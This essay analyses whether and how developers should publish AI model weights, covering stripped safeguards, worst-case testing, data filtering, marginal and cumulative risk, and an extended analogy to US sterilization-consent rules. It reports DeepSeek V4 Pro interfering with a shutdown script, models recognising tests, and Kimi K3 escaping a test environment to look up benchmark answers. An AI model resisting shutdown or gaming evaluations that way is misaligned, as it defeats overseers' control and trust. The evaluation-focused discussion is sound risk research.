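A model can have several layers of protection, and publishing the weights affects each differently.

| Protection | What remains after release |
|---|---|
| Filters and account checks on the developer's servers | Nothing, unless whoever runs the copy adds their own |
| Filters published alongside the weights | They help honest businesses, but any user can leave them out |
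| Refusals that the developer trained into the model | They can work until someone changes the model |
| Gaps in the model's dangerous knowledge | They tend to last longest, but someone with the missing material may fill them |

Enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). At best, a developer can make harmful changes take a lot of work. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

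Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data eroded a model's safeguards. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write up medical notes could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

A corrected version would protect only those who install it, and an attacker who benefits from the flaw will keep the old copy.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without guardrails

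Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives an idea of how much the outer layers matter, because it tested the August version of the model with and without additional guardrails. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, at a fee agreed in advance, but had no say in the tests or the findings.

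This evaluation included the shutdown-script test mentioned earlier, with rates of 40% without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI also tried to talk the model out of its safeguards, adapting each attempt to the model's replies. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, most for biological risks, so anyone who runs the model without them loses the most protection there.

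The true rates could be higher or lower than the shutdown figures because the model often recognised that it was in a test. It may have behaved better than usual or treated the script as a puzzle to solve.

Even so, the result counts against part of the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI the same month. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of that framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes the risk worse than hosting does. The result is at least some evidence that it does, because the model interferes with its own shutdown more than three times as often without guardrails, and anyone who downloads it can run it that way.

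Concordia AI used a programming interface and had no access to the model's internals, so the 40% describes DeepSeek's own model without its outer protections, not a copy someone had changed. The built-in protections may not be much of an obstacle. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier found them brittle in high-risk areas.

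The evaluation also came too late to inform the release of V4 Pro, which anyone could already download when Concordia AI published its results in November. The results could still inform DeepSeek's next release, which the company's new testing policy will cover.

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends giving auditors full access to the model. An auditor who can only send questions and read answers cannot assess what the model could do after someone modifies it.

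### What worst-case testing measures

A worst-case test estimates how much dangerous skill a particular kind of attacker could get out of the weights. The testers set the attacker's expertise, money and time. They then make the most dangerous copy of the model they can within those limits and compare its scores with those of human experts or other models, or with a threshold the developer has set.

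A low score suggests that weaker attackers would also fail, at least with current methods. A high score is harder to interpret because most of the tests are harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack. A model might be good at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions but still be unable to help an untrained person complete the practical work.

Results also depend on what kind of attacker the testers assume. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that developers often leave this unstated, and proposes that they specify six attributes before testing, including technical skill, money and how long the attacker will work. If they don't, two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same weights because one assumed a lone novice and the other a well-funded group.

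### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In July 2025, about a week before the planned launch of gpt-oss, Sam Altman announced another delay. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as saying that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and "review high-risk areas", and that it did not know how long this would take. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying that the standard was so high because "this one can't be deprecated."

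OpenAI published the model on 5 August, less than four weeks later, together with a study of the worst an attacker could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make copies of the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

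OpenAI mainly asked whether such an attacker could raise the model to the level the company calls High. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

The researchers compared the altered copy with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the altered copy performed in biology.

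| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Detailed questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
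| Average of four tests from the non-profit SecureBio | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |

The altered copy did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

Hacking ability improved much less. The altered copy did slightly better than the original in professional-level hacking contests, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 did better than both. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. The original had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon.

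Repeated attempts might have made up for some of that. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it tried each one 367 times. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden inside a company's live network probably could not.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered copies did not reach High in either area. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

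This was a reasonable basis for publishing, but the margin was thin. Scores close to o3's were reassuring only because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a mistake about o3 would carry over to gpt-oss. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its hosted products, as High in biology.

The comparison with other open-weight models was more cautious. The researchers did not give those models the same extra training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead.

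### Who checked the work

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. In response, it added a test based on laboratory procedures that nobody could find online, replaced an outdated virology test and tried giving the model better tools.

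In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel criticise OpenAI's decision for being made without external oversight and measured against a changing baseline. The first criticism is too strong if it refers to the testing, which the reviewers clearly improved. It is fair about the decision, because the reviewers could only recommend changes, while OpenAI decided which to accept and whether to publish. The baseline did change, since Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing.

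Petropoulos and colleagues also report that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release. OpenAI was right to base its decision on altered copies.

When Thinking Machines assessed Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, it instead gave four outside organisations early access so that they could test Inkling themselves. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested for help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

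The company also ran its own tests, some in 17 languages and with images and audio as well as text, and fine-tuned the model to estimate its worst-case abilities. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It did not treat similar scores as sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, might make an existing danger easier to exploit. A developer that compares only test scores would miss this, because two equally knowledgeable models can differ in how easily a criminal can use them.

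Early access makes it easier for outsiders to find problems that the developer overlooked. A review of the method, like the one for gpt-oss, is better for judging whether the developer assumed a strong enough attacker. A developer can do both before it loses control of the weights.

### How much a good result proves

The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites both statements as evidence that capability tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at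 showing that it is safe.

Anthropic hosted that model, so it could still restrict access if the model later proved dangerous. A developer that had published the weights after an equally inconclusive result would not have that option. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that tests of open-weight models trigger concern at lower levels of ability than tests of hosted models.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the training data in their gpt-oss study was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model only basic tools, so an attacker with better ones might get more out of it. The study could not test techniques that did not exist yet, and later work can improve old weights cheaply, as happened with Llama 3.1.

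Nobody seems to have measured what share of dangerous models worst-case testing catches, so a developer can only guess this figure, which the worked example above depends on.

The time available for testing matters too. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of the model's hacking skills by the British institute and its American counterpart. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was well behind American ones at exploiting software flaws, but carries a warning that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

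In August, K3 drew new scrutiny for escaping a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then, Moonshot's date for publishing the weights had passed. Longer testing might not have revealed this behaviour beforehand, but outsiders had little chance to look for it in eleven days.

### Keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer that expects to publish weights can also try to make the model less dangerous from the start by filtering material about weapons or other dangerous subjects out of the training data. This should last longer than a trained refusal, which may leave the knowledge in the model. Someone who wanted to misuse the filtered model would first have to teach it the subject.

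Good experimental evidence supports this in biology. UK AISI describes joint research with the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering the training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Filtering did not significantly reduce the model's general performance. Casper and colleagues report that it used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but also discarded many harmless documents. Medical researchers might notice that loss more than other users.

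Filtering worked much less well for gpt-oss. OpenAI reused a filter for hazardous weapons-related material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see whether this cut had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology tests.

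This result is weak evidence against filtering in general. Halving the biology in a model's training data still leaves a lot of it, so the study mainly shows that halving is not enough. Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful interpretation, that an attacker might gain little by training the model on the missing biology.

The effect of filtering depends on the subject removed as well as the amount. From the studies so far, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can create lasting gaps when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency such as toxic language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills closely tied to useful ones, such as hacking, which draws on much of the same knowledge as defending a network.

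A model may also infer some of the missing knowledge from harmless texts, and filtering doesn't stop it from looking information up. OpenAI found that web access substantially improves its models' results on tests of biological risk, so testing a filtered model without a search tool may understate how dangerous it is with one.

Developers also have to filter the training data long before they decide whether to release the model. Errors are easy to make across so much text in so many languages, and a developer may discover them only after training ends. Correcting them could then mean training the model again from scratch. A company that has already paid for one training run will be tempted to publish the model it has.

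### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removal

Moonshot tried removal in the difficult case of hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from its new model's training so that the open release would not exceed what freely available models could already do. Moonshot announced the model on 23 October 2026, with the weights to follow by 4 November. To measure the effect, it also trained a version without the cuts and tested both on exploiting real software flaws.

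| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This lowered its score to 81%, below the 85.7% scored by DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. But the removal took away only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3. An attacker who switched from Kimi K3 to the new model could still exploit more than twice as many of these flaws.

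One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Eliminating the hacking skill might make a model much worse at programming.

The timing of the removal may be another reason. The new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot therefore probably removed material only from that later stage, so the model kept whatever its base had already learned about attacks. The successful biology research filtered the data before the model's initial training, so Moonshot's result does not show how well early filtering would work for hacking.

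Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both scores, because the higher one is more useful for judging the release. The released model scored 81%. Nearly the same model scored 90.5% after learning the removed material, which other people can now try to teach the released one.

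## Count what other developers have released or will release

A woman's fertility does not depend on what other patients choose, but a developer that withholds its weights may protect nobody if an equally capable model is already public. Moonshot relied on this reasoning when it tried to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills at the level of freely available models.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk became a standard term in this debate in early 2024, through work led by Sayash Kapoor at Princeton and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* applies the term to deliberate misuse and compares open models with both closed models and older technology. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if a web search finds the same instructions.

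*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, lists the six steps of their method:

1. Specify who might misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Show what the release would add to the risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
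6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Few studies get through all six. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. According to *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's findings, the model turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, explains that visiting a malicious website was enough to let the attacker take files from a Firefox user's computer.

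That is good evidence of a dangerous ability. Estimating the marginal risk would also require knowing what a skilled hacker would charge for the same work, whether another available model could do it as cheaply, and how quickly Firefox's fixes could reach users.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered the marginal risk of open weights in its 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later, and it recommended that the government keep collecting evidence.

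Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors looked at seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had mostly not assessed the marginal risk clearly. They thought it was low in some areas, including the use of AI to find software flaws, but expected it to change as models and defences improved. It has clearly changed for hacking, since a model anyone can download can now build attacks on a major browser. But Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

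A release should be compared with the alternatives that the attackers in question can actually use, because the choice of alternative can decide the result. A hosted model with the same test scores is a poor substitute for released weights if its developer blocks most attempts at misuse. But some criminals get past those controls or buy unauthorised access, so hosted models cannot be left out entirely.

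The cost of running a model matters too. AISI compared pairs of open and closed models that performed about equally on its narrower hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In another pair, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets could gain a lot from a cheaper model, even if it is no more skilled than an existing one.

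### How far open models trail closed ones

The developer of a leading closed model needs to know how soon attackers would have an equivalent anyway. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

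The gap is wider for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3, the top open model on its index of hacking ability, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the leading American one | 177 days |
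| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the most capable since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

Part of the spread comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. At release, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so open models have not been catching up steadily.

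The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because some models have seen the public questions in training. Open models may therefore be further behind than public tests suggest. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

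When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for almost four weeks and had a higher score, 337 to 323. In general ability, Ergo gave attackers little they could not already download, although it might still be better at something dangerous that the index does not measure. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, so if Anthropic had published that model's weights that week, no existing open model would have matched it.

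*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued prematurely in June that Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview no longer mattered. The best open model for hacking that AISI had tested by July matched Claude models from before Mythos, and the institute warned that its results were not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the leap Mythos had made.

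GLM-5.3 then made similar abilities available to anyone, according to Fasano and colleagues. Its weights came out on 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. So Anthropic could not prevent these abilities from spreading, but it probably delayed their spread and gave selected defenders a head start.

It is less clear how much harm the delay prevented. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had become public in April, with more cyberattacks but no sudden break. This was before "Black October", a run of critical software flaws that included one in GitLab. At the end of October, Lambert largely stood by the argument, but was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word.

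### The worked example with a rival

In the earlier option-value example, if a dangerous model would cause a loss L of 50, hosting for one period while learning is worth 15.6 and publishing now is worth 15.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will publish an equal model in the first period, whatever the developer does. If the model is dangerous, the loss will probably happen anyway, so the developer's release adds only a fifth of that loss on average.

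Publish now = 20 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 50) = 19

Host, then decide = 6 + (0.9 × 10) + 0.1 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6) = 15.92

The last part of the second line covers a model that turns out to be dangerous. The developer publishes it if the rival has already published, since the harm has already happened, and otherwise keeps hosting it. Publishing now is better by about 3 and remains better for any loss up to 204, compared with 44 without a rival.

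This calculation is one-sided because it assumes that the rival's model could fully replace the developer's, but only for attackers. A hospital that wants to run a model offline could use the rival's. If the rival's model also provides all the extra benefit of open weights, the developer's choice matters only in the one case in five where the rival doesn't release its weights. Waiting is then still better, but by 0.12 instead of 0.6.

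A developer's weights usually keep some of their extra benefit after a rival's release. An organisation that cannot use Chinese models would gain from Ergo even with Kimi K3.1 Pro available, and competition between open models may make both cheaper to use. Publishing now is better if the weights keep at least 4% of their extra benefit when L is 50, 35% when L is 100, and nearly all of it when L is 200.

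The 80% is also open to question. Rivals sometimes announce a release in advance. Moonshot's promise to publish the weights of its latest model, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gave other developers up to twelve days' warning. But plans can change, as they did in 2025, when Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future models closed.

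How confident the developer needs to be depends on the possible loss. The table assumes again that the rival's release leaves the benefits unchanged.

| Possible loss L | Chance of a rival release above which publishing now is better |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

A fairly small chance of a rival release is enough to justify releasing the weights if the loss would be modest. If the loss would be catastrophic, the developer would have to be nearly sure that a rival would publish at about the same time.

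Developers also influence each other. Two developers may both publish because each expects the other to, even though each would have waited if it were alone. Restraint can spread too. Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private after hearing the argument for a norm of caution.

### Small additions over many releases

Bengio and colleagues warn that the total risk from many releases can rise substantially even if the marginal risk of each one looks acceptable.

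Suppose developers agree that a new open model may cause at most 10% more expected harm than the most dangerous one already available. If they release six models a year, each at that limit, expected harm rises by 77% in one year and more than triples in two. This happens even though every developer keeps to the rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

The baseline can also move faster than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks on Moonshot's hacking test as Moonshot's open model from the summer, but it did not raise the best open score because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already ahead. Comparing the two newer models is the right way to judge what Moonshot's release added, but defenders need to know how much more capable attackers have become since the summer.

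Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed how much risk they should accept. Developers could do this simply by comparing each new model with the models available at a fixed earlier date, as well as with the latest competing model.

Such a review has limited value if only one company acts on it, because a single developer that stops publishing weights will hardly slow the rise while others continue. Accumulation is therefore a better argument for a limit that applies to everyone than for restraint by one company. Antibiotics are a closer medical parallel here than sterilization. One prescription adds very little to bacterial resistance but millions add a great deal, so doctors have shared guidelines on prescribing them.

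### When the most optimistic developer decides

A common limit would also help with errors of judgement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone, the action will happen too often, because only one of them has to overestimate its value.

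Suppose five developers have similar models that are all too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe. If one developer makes this mistake and releases its weights, they are public permanently, however careful the others were. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%.

These figures assume that developers make mistakes independently. If they all use the same tests and have the same blind spots, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes always coincided, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10% however many developers there were. Real developers probably fall somewhere between these two extremes, since they share many public benchmarks but also run their own tests.

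In medicine, too, a patient whose surgeon refuses to sterilize her can ask others until one agrees, so the most willing surgeon decides. But that surgeon operates only on someone who wants the operation, while the most optimistic developer puts at risk people who never asked for the release.

One remedy is to treat other developers' caution as evidence. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and each developer's tests miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones. A developer whose own test finds the model safe would estimate about a 1% chance that it is dangerous. If the developer then learns that four independent developers tested equivalent models and found them dangerous, that estimate should rise to about 85%.

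But the developer has to know why the others held back. Most closed developers sell access to their models, so they have a commercial reason to keep the weights private even if they consider them safe. Their decision not to release is therefore weak evidence of risk. Shared test results would be much more informative, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that members of the group talk to each other where possible. Where they can't, the paper suggests that each member lean towards what the group as a whole would decide.

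The same reasoning changes the example with a rival, where the relevant figure is the chance that someone else will publish the model if it is dangerous. With four other developers, each with a 10% chance of error, that chance is 34%. If L is 100 and the benefits are unchanged, publishing now is worth about 13.4 and waiting about 15.7, so the developer should wait. Rivals that test carefully will publish many safe models and few dangerous ones, so a developer that estimates the 80% from how often its rivals publish will tend to be too willing to publish a dangerous model itself.

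### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

Marginal risk is easiest to accept for a model that is less capable than others. OpenAI approved gpt-oss for release partly because it was less capable than closed models, including GPT-5, which the company launched two days later. If every developer followed this example, the most capable models would always be closed.

Ben Brooks argues against that outcome in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Brooks's main worry is "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent essential technology from a few companies and cannot inspect or adapt it. Developers had already shared more than 140,000 adapted versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models. Brooks would therefore allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable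 risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce.

Brooks would, if necessary, let governments require outside tests before release and a written justification of the decision. Brooks also points out that others besides a model's developer can guard against misuse. For example, banks can block fraudulent payments, and laboratories that make genetic material can screen orders.

But part of the argument is out of date. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which is no longer a reasonable description of hacking after Mythos and GLM-5.3.

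The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes the danger much more seriously but reaches a similar conclusion about some models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, which Greenblatt wrote soon after Claude Opus 4 launched in 2025, considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than there would be if only well-guarded closed models had this ability.

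Most of the estimate comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster. Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about three times as large, or some of the pandemics would have to be much deadlier. Greenblatt acknowledges that the estimate is very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many competent bioterrorists there are.

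Greenblatt still thinks releasing such models probably does more good than harm. Open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that risk could save more lives than would be lost because of the release. Without that reduction, Greenblatt would consider the release harmful. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely should therefore be more opposed to publishing these models than Greenblatt is.

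The research benefit may also be smaller than it looks. One commenter on the post said safety researchers had barely used the large DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of that benefit by releasing small models, which would reach dangerous levels of ability later than large ones. Greenblatt also says the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

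Greenblatt expects release to do more harm than good once a model can speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can copy itself and survive without human help. The case for release also weakens if a model can accelerate research on new biological weapons. Even for less capable models, Greenblatt would regard release as "unilateral and aggressive" unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision.

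Brooks's demand for solid evidence works reasonably well for a model that is less capable than existing open ones, especially if the likely harm is fraud or hacking, which people can observe as it grows. But it works badly for the first open model to cross one of Greenblatt's thresholds, because convincing evidence of harm would come only after the release.

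## Settle whose consent the decision needs

Greenblatt's objection to a "unilateral" release is about who decides. In medicine, the decision to be sterilized clearly belongs to the patient, and the safeguards exist to make sure that she is competent, understands the operation and has chosen it freely. Her agreement can settle the matter because she will live with most of the consequences.

ACOG therefore treats respect for the patient's reproductive autonomy as the main concern. Doctors should bring up vasectomy where it is an option, and have and record a specific conversation with her about no longer being able to conceive spontaneously. It is not their role to judge whether she ought to become a parent.

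### How abuse led to the federal rules

American authorities long ignored this principle for people they thought should not have children. State and federally funded programmes sterilized many poor women and women from racial minorities against their will. *Committee Opinion No. 695* (2017), ACOG's previous statement on the subject, describes both this wrong and a second one, in which other women who wanted the operation could not get it.

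In 1973, staff of a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilization of two sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed a form with an X, believing that the girls would get contraceptive injections. The family sued, and the court found that officials had pressed other poor people into sterilization by threatening their welfare benefits. The Office of Population Affairs' *Supporting Statement Part A for Information Collection Requirements* (2025) traces today's federal sterilization regulations to that lawsuit, *Relf v. Weinberger*, and similar incidents. The government published the final rules in 1978.

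The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older* sets the conditions for sterilization in federally funded family planning projects, and Medicaid has parallel ones. The patient must be at least 21 when she consents. She must then wait at least 30 days, and her consent expires after 180. Premature birth or emergency abdominal surgery can shorten the wait to 72 hours, but for a premature birth she must have consented at least 30 days before her due date.

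*Informed consent*, a Medicaid rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, also regulates what the patient is told. The person taking consent must describe the alternatives, explain that the operation is considered irreversible, and tell the patient that she can change her mind without losing care or federal benefits. That assurance counters the threat of such losses, which officials had used before the Relf case. Nobody may take consent from a woman who is in labour, seeking an abortion or under the influence of alcohol or drugs. States can add requirements, but under the federal rule a woman's consent is valid without her husband's, even if state law requires his.

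In January 2025 the Office of Population Affairs planned to update the regulations and the consent form within a year. By June the government was asking only to extend the existing form for three years, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Request* (2025). It reissued the form in July with an expiry date of 31 July 2028, according to the Louisiana Department of Health's notice to doctors, *Updated Sterilization Consent Form* (2025). The regulations still included the minimum age and the 30-day wait in mid-June 2026.

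### What happened to women who asked

The wait matters most to women who want the operation right after giving birth, when they are already in hospital and still have insurance. More than half of female sterilizations reportedly take place then. *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* explains that a woman with Medicaid has to sign the form during prenatal care. A woman who sees a doctor only late in pregnancy, or not at all, can therefore miss the deadline.

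Potter (2021) studied 426 publicly insured women in Texas who wanted sterilization after delivery. Only 219 (51%) had the operation before they went home. Three months later, another 23 had obtained it, and 156 of the remaining 184 still wanted it. Hospital records would have missed most of the unmet demand, because 145 of the 207 women who left without the operation mentioned wanting it only when the researchers prompted them.

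Privately insured women are more likely than women with Medicaid to be sterilized after delivery. Contemporary OB/GYN (2024) reports a study of women whose births were unwanted, in which Medicaid patients had 56% lower odds of sterilization after delivery than comparable privately insured women. If half of the privately insured women had the operation, about 31% of the women with Medicaid would. *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* (Godcharles, Carney and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gap at a Philadelphia hospital. Its counts imply that, among patients who asked for the operation, 54% of those with Medicaid had it before discharge, compared with 68% of those with commercial insurance.

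Estimates of pregnancies after unfulfilled sterilization requests vary widely. The oldest and highest comes from a 2010 study by Thurman and Janecek, which HCPLive reported. The most reassuring comes from *Reproductive outcomes of patients with unfulfilled postpartum permanent contraception requests*, which covers women who arrived for delivery with a signed Medicaid form.

| Study | Follow-up | Pregnant after not getting the operation | Pregnant among women who had not asked for it |
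|---|---|---|---|
| Thurman and Janecek, in HCPLive | 1 year | 46.7% | 22.3% |
| Potter | 18 months | 12.5%, counting only pregnancies likely to go to term | No comparison |
| *Reproductive outcomes of patients with unfulfilled postpartum permanent contraception requests* | 18 months | 15.0% | 27.1% |
| Godcharles and colleagues | 1 year | 7.1% | 6.2% |

The women in the 2010 study were mostly undocumented immigrants, who may have struggled to get any contraception after leaving hospital. The Philadelphia figure is based on five pregnancies. The last column is also a poor measure of harm, because some women who never asked for sterilization wanted another baby. Women who had asked for it and conceived anyway most likely didn't want another, so even where the two rates are similar, the pregnancies in the third column were probably unwanted more often.

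It is hard to say how many sterilization requests go unfulfilled because of the waiting period. Godcharles and colleagues cite several studies in which a missing or invalid Medicaid form was the most common reason for an unfulfilled request. But in the study of women who arrived with a signed form, only 39.7% had the operation. Some of those forms may have been signed too recently to be valid, but probably not most.

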